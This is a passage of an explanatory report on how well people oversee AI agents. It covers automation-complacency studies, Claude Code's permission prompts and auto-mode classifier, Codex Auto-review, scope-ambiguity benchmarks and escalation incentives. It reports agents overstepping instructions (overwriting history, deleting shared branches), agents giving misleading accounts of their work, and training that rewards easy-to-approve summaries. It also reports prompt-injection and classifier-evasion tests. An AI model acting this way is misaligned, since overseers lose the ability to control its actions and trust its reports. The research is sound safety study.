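2. The program caught most of them and corrected each within four seconds. If it missed one, the participant had up to ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key.
3. In one group, the program's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these participants and nine for the other half. In the other group, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.
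4. After 100 minutes, the program stopped catching faults altogether for the last 20 minutes.

Participants soon caught more than 80% of the faults the program missed when its reliability alternated, but their catch rate stayed low when its reliability was constant. The constant-reliability group improved once the program failed completely, though it never caught up with the other group.

On average, the program missed the same number of faults in both groups, four or five per block, so the difference came from how steady its performance was. Participants whose program missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose program missed two. People may therefore stop checking a system that isn't usually right, as long as it behaves consistently. But the experiment had only 24 people divided into four subgroups, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the error rate.

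Participants probably neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions. The researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because a program would watch the gauges, but also told them to catch whatever it missed. A deployer gives staff a similar message when it introduces an agent to free them for other work. But both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap between the groups.

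Complacency is hard to see while the automation works. Suppose a program catches 87.5% of faults and a careful person catches 80% of the faults it misses. Together they catch 97.5%. With a careless person who catches only 30% of the missed faults, the total is still about 91%. If the program stops working, the careful person catches 80% of all faults and the careless one catches 30%.

### Attention and expertise

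In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain that when several tasks compete for people's attention, they give less of it to the task a machine seems to be handling. The 1993 experiments fit this account, because participants who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied. One result from 1992 fits less well. Participants who checked the gauges more carefully did no worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, so they must have had some attention to spare.

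People may also automate a task so that they can give it less attention. In another experiment in the 1992 report, a program took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. Participants steered better when it handled the gauges or the fuel, although the benefit shrank with practice. They also had to report any odd behavior in the automated task. They reported half of the oddities in steering, but only a quarter of those in fuel management, which was more complex.

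Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals. A deployer therefore can't rely on hiring senior reviewers or reminding them to be careful. Expertise still matters, because a reviewer who does look at the order history has to be able to recognize a wrong refund.

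The effect is not universal. In one simulated air traffic control task, computer help did not make people less alert or worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft.

### Errors that rarely appear

People can also miss errors while looking for them. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to overlook a target more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported it in 2005 from laboratory experiments in which people searched images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those jobs differ from the laboratory task in difficulty as well as in how rare targets are.

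*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a hospital experiment that tested the effect of rarity by using the same cases twice, so that difficulty stayed the same. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work, where cancer was rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, a larger share than in the special session.

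The rarity of each kind of error matters as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent might get 10% of refunds wrong, mostly because of date errors, but send money to the wrong person only once in a thousand refunds. Reviewers who are good at catching the date errors could still miss a payment to the wrong person.

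Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for missed targets. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase detection, which is evidence against the explanation that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. Having two people search together did not help either. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues against early quitting as the cause, at least when the images move. In some simpler tasks, people miss targets because they press the wrong key too quickly, and they correct themselves if they get the chance.

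A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose the refund shop's reviewers still see 200 proposals a week, but a better agent gets only one wrong instead of 20. Because errors are now so rare, the reviewers' catch rate falls from 75% to 50%, yet missed errors drop from five a week to one every two weeks. The shop still spends $350 a week on review, so the cost of each error stopped rises from about $23 to $700. Reviewing small refunds is no longer worth the money, so checking less is sometimes the correct response. The danger is that reviewers check everything less, including the few decisions where an error would be very expensive.

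### Loss of skill through disuse

A reviewer who is paying attention and expects errors may still lack the skill to recognize them, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

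This kind of loss takes longer to appear than a laboratory session lasts. In the 1992 experiment where the program took over one task at a time, participants showed no lasting loss of performance when they went back to manual control after ten minutes. Research on colonoscopy published in 2025 provides evidence of a slower loss. Doctors working without AI found growths in a smaller share of patients after their clinics had started using AI than before. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients, but the result is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

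Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with an agent's help may never acquire the skills to judge its work. A refund clerk who has settled thousands of disputes by hand has skills that could fade, while a clerk who started last month and has only approved an agent's proposals may never have developed them.

### Would more minutes per decision help?

More review time helps with some of these problems and not others, so a deployer needs to know why its reviewers are missing errors.

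| Cause of missed errors | Would more minutes per decision help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Yes, if the reviewer has no competing task | Participants with only the gauges to watch detected faults well |
| Rarity of errors | Probably little | Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets |
| Loss of skill | No | The reviewer needs practice at doing the task without the agent |

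A reviewer who has to answer the phone while checking refunds may spend an extra minute of review time on the phone. Protecting the reviewer from interruptions could help more than lengthening the review. Reviewers still need enough time under all three problems, since nobody can check an order history in five seconds.

Unaided practice is a particular problem for a deployer that counts oversight as a cost. If the refund shop's clerks settle 50 refunds a week by hand to keep their skills, minutes per decision rise and the resolution rate falls. The benefit comes only later, if at all, when the clerks catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

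### The fatal crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

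The car's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber's design relied on the operator to act. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

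The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. She had no reprimands and had received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. Her clean record therefore did not show that she watched the road. When Uber did examine videos, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, it found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

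Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, with a tablet to make recording easier. The company told investigators that the change allowed it to run more cars.

The NTSB found that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a colleague who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties. It also found that the change worsened the effects of Uber's poor supervision. However, the board did not include the change in its statement of probable cause or conclude that a second operator would have prevented the crash. It attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight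 of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency.

The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, though the 1992 experiment showed no such difference between its two levels of reliability. But the participants in the simulator neglected the gauges to do work the researchers had given them, while the operator chose to watch television against company rules. The NTSB describes one 26.5-second look away from the road as deliberate.

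The crash also shows a limit of the laboratory finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. The laboratory sessions lasted half an hour, but an operator who supervises a car for a whole shift may find something else to do. Such a job may not meet Sterz and colleagues' self-control condition. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

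### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply the older research to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who moves from doing a task to approving an agent's work gets less practice at the task, has a weaker grasp of its current state, and relies on shortcuts to keep up. They cite experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

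Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself, though they don't measure this in a deployed agent. A tired reviewer approves a proposal because the explanation reads well. The company that built the agent counts the approval as a success and uses it in training. Training then favors confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve and harder to check. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone examined the work.

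Critics might reply that the effects are modest and temporary, because people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues give three answers to this objection:

- A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorize. Following a plan of many steps as it unfolds is harder than judging a web page.
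- People who work with agents already report that they struggle to stay attentive, and an experiment that recorded brain activity found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.
- Agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. Improvements in reasoning can also make some failures worse, such as inventing a tool that does not exist.

The comparison with search engines is fair, but it shows only that adapting to agents will be harder. The evidence about attention is weak here, because self-reports don't measure how many errors people catch, and writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's work. Rapid change might also help reviewers, because the simulator participants stayed alert when the program's reliability kept changing. People might likewise keep checking an agent that behaves differently after each update, provided they notice its mistakes.

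The finding that experts also become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it, is a better answer to the critics. People do adapt to automation, but they may adapt by checking less. Mitchell and colleagues' thesis is less well supported as a claim about oversight itself, because much of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do their own work. A reviewer who regularly does the task unaided might lose little skill. Their paper includes no study that follows a group of agent reviewers over months and compares their catch rates at the start and the end. Until someone runs such a study, the thesis is a plausible prediction. In proposing remedies such as breaks, rotation and planted errors, they assume that deployers can slow or prevent the decline.

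### From gauges to agents

The simulator task most closely resembles oversight in which a person monitors agents and can interrupt them. Someone who supervises several agents while doing other work is in much the same position as a participant handling a joystick, a fuel system and a set of gauges at once. The complacency findings are most likely to apply to this kind of oversight.

The gauge experiments apply less directly to approval prompts. The simulator gave participants no signal when the program missed a fault, and the chance to respond disappeared within ten seconds. A reviewer can't overlook an approval prompt in this way, because the agent waits for an answer. The reviewer can still approve without reading, but that is a different failure, which the experiments didn't test.

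Two differences could make agents harder to oversee than the simulator. First, errors may be harder to see. Anyone who looked could see a stray pointer, but a wrong refund may be apparent only to someone who compares the order history with the policy. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they have done, so even a careful reader of the summary could be deceived. Second, feedback is slower. A participant who caught a fault saw the pointer return to the center at once, but a reviewer may never learn that an approved refund was wrong. An agent with an uneven record can therefore appear steady to its reviewer, and people stopped looking when the system's performance was steady.

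The miss rates from visual search are even harder to apply to agent oversight. Finding a shape in an image takes seconds and little reasoning, while reviewing code or a payment can take minutes and requires knowledge of the task. Rare errors are probably harder to catch in these jobs too, but a deployer shouldn't assume that reviewers will miss 30% or 40% of them. Experiments with coding agents such as Claude Code are more relevant because participants review actions that an agent proposes.

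## What have coding agents shown about approving every action?

Coding agents can delete files, change databases and publish private data, so Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both began by asking users to approve risky actions one at a time. Both companies have since published figures on how users respond to these requests, and both now offer a mode that lets a second AI model decide instead of the user.

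### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command:

1. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects.
2. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts, Anthropic's name for approval prompts.
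3. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.
4. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved. Anthropic compared the answers with those of auto mode's classifier, which judged the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, from which the rest follows:

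| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a month, a catch rate of 13.6% made human review barely worthwhile. A classifier that caught 89% would avert $178,000 of the $200,000 in losses. Having people approve every action the classifier allowed would cost almost $20,000 in their time. At the testers' rate, they would avert about $1,100 in further losses, and even if they caught 60% of the remaining harmful actions, they would avert only about $13,200. A deployer with a classifier this good would lose money by having people review all the remaining actions, though it could still gain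 from showing them the riskiest ones.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The rate for Turan's simulated reviewer fell in a similar way, but it started at 100% and never dropped below 20%. Anthropic's testers were below 20% from the start, so fatigue explains only part of their poor performance. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more prompts.

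### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which users can inspect later through version control.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return.
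3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, looks for exceptions and considers whether the user authorized it.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the session ends.

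Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. A human reviewer who relies on the agent's summary lacks this protection.

With the second stage, software designers also face the same choice as managers of human reviewers, between fewer interruptions and fewer missed dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But in a set of real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

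Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and costs $2,000 if it goes ahead. For every 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful block costs more than about $2.60. The cost could be lower because the agent usually tries another approach, although hundreds of retries would slow a long task. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

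In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

After the return to manual approval, a user who clicks through prompts could undo much of the classifier's protection just when the agent is behaving most suspiciously. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. A user who knows the agent was blocked three times in a row may be more alert than the testers were, but the experiment did not test this.

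### What approval rates can prove

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be right, but the override rate, the 3% of prompts that users reject, doesn't show how many harmful commands they approve.

The experiment provides the missing catch rate, at least for its testers. If 1% of real commands were harmful and users caught 13.6% of them, only about one rejection in 22 would stop a harmful command. Users would make the rest for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach.

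In March, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half by August. Override rates can fall because the agent improves or because users become less careful. The most cautious users may also have switched to auto mode, which would have removed them from the figures.

Users' settings are better evidence that they dislike the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. Without a classifier, these users would often have no check at all. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who bypass the checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

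OpenAI has seen the same behavior. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that frustrated users switch off Codex's restrictions, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't fully understand. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what they can affect. In its Auto-review mode, a separate agent decides whether an action may run outside the sandbox.

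OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions from its own staff shows how few then reach a person:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved by the separate agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of these actions, compared with three under Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review usually reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200. In a separate test on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far, close to the 89% that Claude Code's classifier blocked. The two companies used different cases, so the similar rates don't mean the systems are equally good. OpenAI's article doesn't report a catch rate for people, so there is no second measurement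 to confirm Anthropic's experiment.

### Do people review plans better than commands?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single commands. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. Users have more to consider and fewer interruptions, so they may well be paying more attention.

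But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to edit it. Claude Code's prompt includes the option "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who prefers a different software library would choose that option even if the plan was safe. People who ask for plans may also be more careful or have harder tasks.

If 10 of 100 plans contained a dangerous step and users rejected 39 plans purely on taste, they would reject about four of the dangerous plans by chance. The revised versions could still contain the dangerous step. Testing whether people review plans well would require planting known flaws in the plans, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

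Reviewing plans also catches different errors than reviewing commands does. A plan to delete old branches (separate lines of work on the code) may be sensible even if the command that carries it out would delete a colleague's work. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. A user could have carefully approved the plan and still missed that mistake.

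A randomized trial gives another reason to doubt higher-level review. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to assess a policy with the help of Claude Code. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

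Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured how much the analysts deferred to the agent, not how many errors they missed. They might have resisted a bad suggestion. The agent's preference for the final recommendation also had no statistically significant effect on what they recommended. Still, these were experts making the kind of decision that is supposed to be left to people, and a random choice by the agent determined most of the analysis. Having people review plans instead of commands may not be enough if the agent also writes the argument for the plan.

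### How far the experiment's result applies

Paid testers had little reason to protect a test environment. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read the dangerous command more carefully, which would make 13.6% too low. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and a subtler mistake would probably have been harder to spot. The figure could therefore be too low or too high for real users, but it would have to be off by a very large amount for routine approval to match the classifier on these commands.

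Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users let it run for longer. It reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It also designed a classifier to block destructive commands and tested it on clearly dangerous ones, which may have favored the classifier. The 89% figure is therefore a poor estimate for less obvious dangers, though the human result is no less credible.

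Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It had a model grade the harm in each session, with serious harm defined as anything at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

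This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so those who follow the advice would do their riskiest work in manual mode. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do harm and make auto mode look worse than it is.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and manual approval would look safer. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

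Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Trajectory Labs tried each of 72 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads) ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode explains little of this result. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier directly with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

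In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This approach depends less on a person's or a classifier's judgment in the moment, although an agent with less access can also do less work.

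The biggest gap in Anthropic's experiment is that it compared auto mode only with routine approval. A deployer could instead show people a few commands chosen for their risk, with the affected files and their owners listed beside each one. Choosing cases in a similar way worked well in the Swedish breast-screening trial. The experiment's results are strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, but they don't show how well people would review fewer commands with more information about each.

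### When the user has not stated the limits

A classifier does far worse when whether an action is dangerous depends on what the user meant. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a test made up of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling old computing jobs. Each task had a list of targets the agent was allowed to change, as well as similar targets it had to leave alone.

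In a test designed to be ambiguous, Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets (95% CI 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the actions its classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the targets and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

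In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

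None of the three classifiers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The rates can't be used to rank the products, because each classifier judged only its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions than the other agents.

The main problem was unstated limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor the agent's tool results, such as deleting only the user's own files. Giving the classifiers more information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall, because knowing who owns a file doesn't help if nobody has said that ownership matters.

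Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the limits to each request. The classifiers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Claude Code left everything in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

These statements came from the test's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A real user may forget a limit or not know that a colleague's files are nearby. Even so, the result suggests that people could better use the time they now spend on prompts by stating what the request covers. The user is often the only one who knows this, and stating it once may protect more than approving fifty commands.

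The same knowledge could give a careful human reviewer an advantage over a classifier on ambiguous tasks. Neither AmPermBench study tested people, so nobody knows how large that advantage would be or whether it would last through a long series of prompts.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Some users already supervise coding agents by interrupting them instead of approving every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

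Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures less favorably and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let Claude work without intervening in about 91% of turns.

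Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. When Anthropic examined why people interrupt Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to give it missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% stopped it because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% wanted to take the next step themselves. So an interruption rate of 9% doesn't mean users found an error in 9% of turns.

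The study's findings also have other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely someone is watching. Claude Code's settings at the time required new users to approve each action, and some people may have been slow to change them. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because developers can test and review code before release, while a refund agent's supervisor cannot test a payment before sending it.

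Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the first point. The case for monitoring is weaker because neither study measured how many dangerous actions people catch when they watch an agent instead of answering approval prompts.

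### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans. By late September, a later version had extended the default further, according to Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

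By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, as do automated runs with no user present. Users can choose manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

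Experienced users approved actions one at a time before they let Claude act without asking, and that may have taught them which commands to check carefully. New users now start with the classifier and may never get that practice.

Approving every action was becoming impractical. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Some auto mode customers have moved review to the end of the task. At Adobe and Nuro, for example, engineers check finished code changes. This works for unreleased code, but it is too late if a command has already deleted a live database.

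Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them.

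## Do agents learn not to ask for help?

A deployer that wants fewer escalations can pressure its agent as well as its staff. The most direct way is through the agent's instructions, such as those in auto mode that encourage Claude to keep working instead of asking questions. The company that built the agent can also add pressure if it trains or selects models by how many tasks they finish alone. It has a commercial reason to do this if it earns nothing from escalated cases.

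### When asking pays

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned the most reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task, 0.6 for asking a person and 0 for a wrong action. The agent then earns more on average by asking than by acting whenever its chance of success is below 60%.

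More generally, if asking earns r and a wrong action costs a penalty of w, the agent should ask when

p − w × (1 − p) < r

which simplifies to

p < (r + w) ÷ (1 + w)

| Reward for asking (r) | Penalty for a wrong action (w) | Ask when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | Never ask |

In the last row, asking a question scores no higher than making a mistake, so an agent scores better on average by guessing, even with a 1% chance of success. Some widely used tests of agents score many of their tasks this way.

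### How benchmarks score a handoff

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents on simulated requests, with a language model playing the customer. An agent scores 1 on a task if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information. Otherwise it scores 0. *Divergent Paths* (2026) shows that researchers still use this kind of rule for the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench.

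Suppose the correct outcome is a refund. An agent that hands the case to a person without issuing the refund leaves the database unchanged and scores 0, the same as an agent that refunds the wrong order. The agent loses no points for asking the customer questions, so the scoring discourages it from asking for help only when that means handing over unfinished work.

An agent can also pass some tasks by handing the customer to a person, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. For example, if a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that immediately handed every customer to a person could presumably score about the same.

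Partial credit can still give an agent that asks for help the same score as one that makes a mistake. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes an additional τ²-bench measure, the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. An agent that completes three of four expected actions and then asks a person for help would get 75%, the same as one that gets the fourth action wrong.

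Coding benchmarks usually give the agent complete instructions, so it has no reason to ask questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked. They argue that current training has a similar gap, because it rewards task completion and user preference but doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much these incentives have changed any particular model.

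### How readily models escalate

If training had generally taught models not to ask for help, they should escalate too rarely when they have the choice. The April 2026 experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, described earlier, provides evidence on this. Each of eight models predicted a real human decision, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, and was given a figure for how accurate such predictions were. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

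That accuracy is the model's implicit threshold. A threshold of 75% treats one error as being as bad as four escalations.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

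Six of the eight models escalated more readily than a 75% threshold would justify, so the study doesn't support the idea that models in general have learned not to ask. Caution didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

Overconfidence can cancel out a cautious threshold. If a model has a threshold of 75% but overestimates its accuracy by 15 points, it will act on cases where its real chance of being right is only 60%. This is a common risk, since most of the models' estimates were too high.

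DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to improve two models' choices by telling them that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, letting them reason more, or doing both. The table shows how often each model made the right choice given that cost ratio.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Statement of costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
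| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Adding one sentence about costs improved GPT-5-mini's choices by 11 points. An instruction to avoid escalation would probably affect some models too, though the researchers didn't test one. More reasoning alone made Qwen predict more accurately but also escalate less, so its choices were no better overall.

Training worked best, as long as the model had the accuracy figure. The researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on worked examples that compared the expected cost of acting with the cost of escalating. This taught it to weigh costs, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. Without the figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, which was generally too high. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

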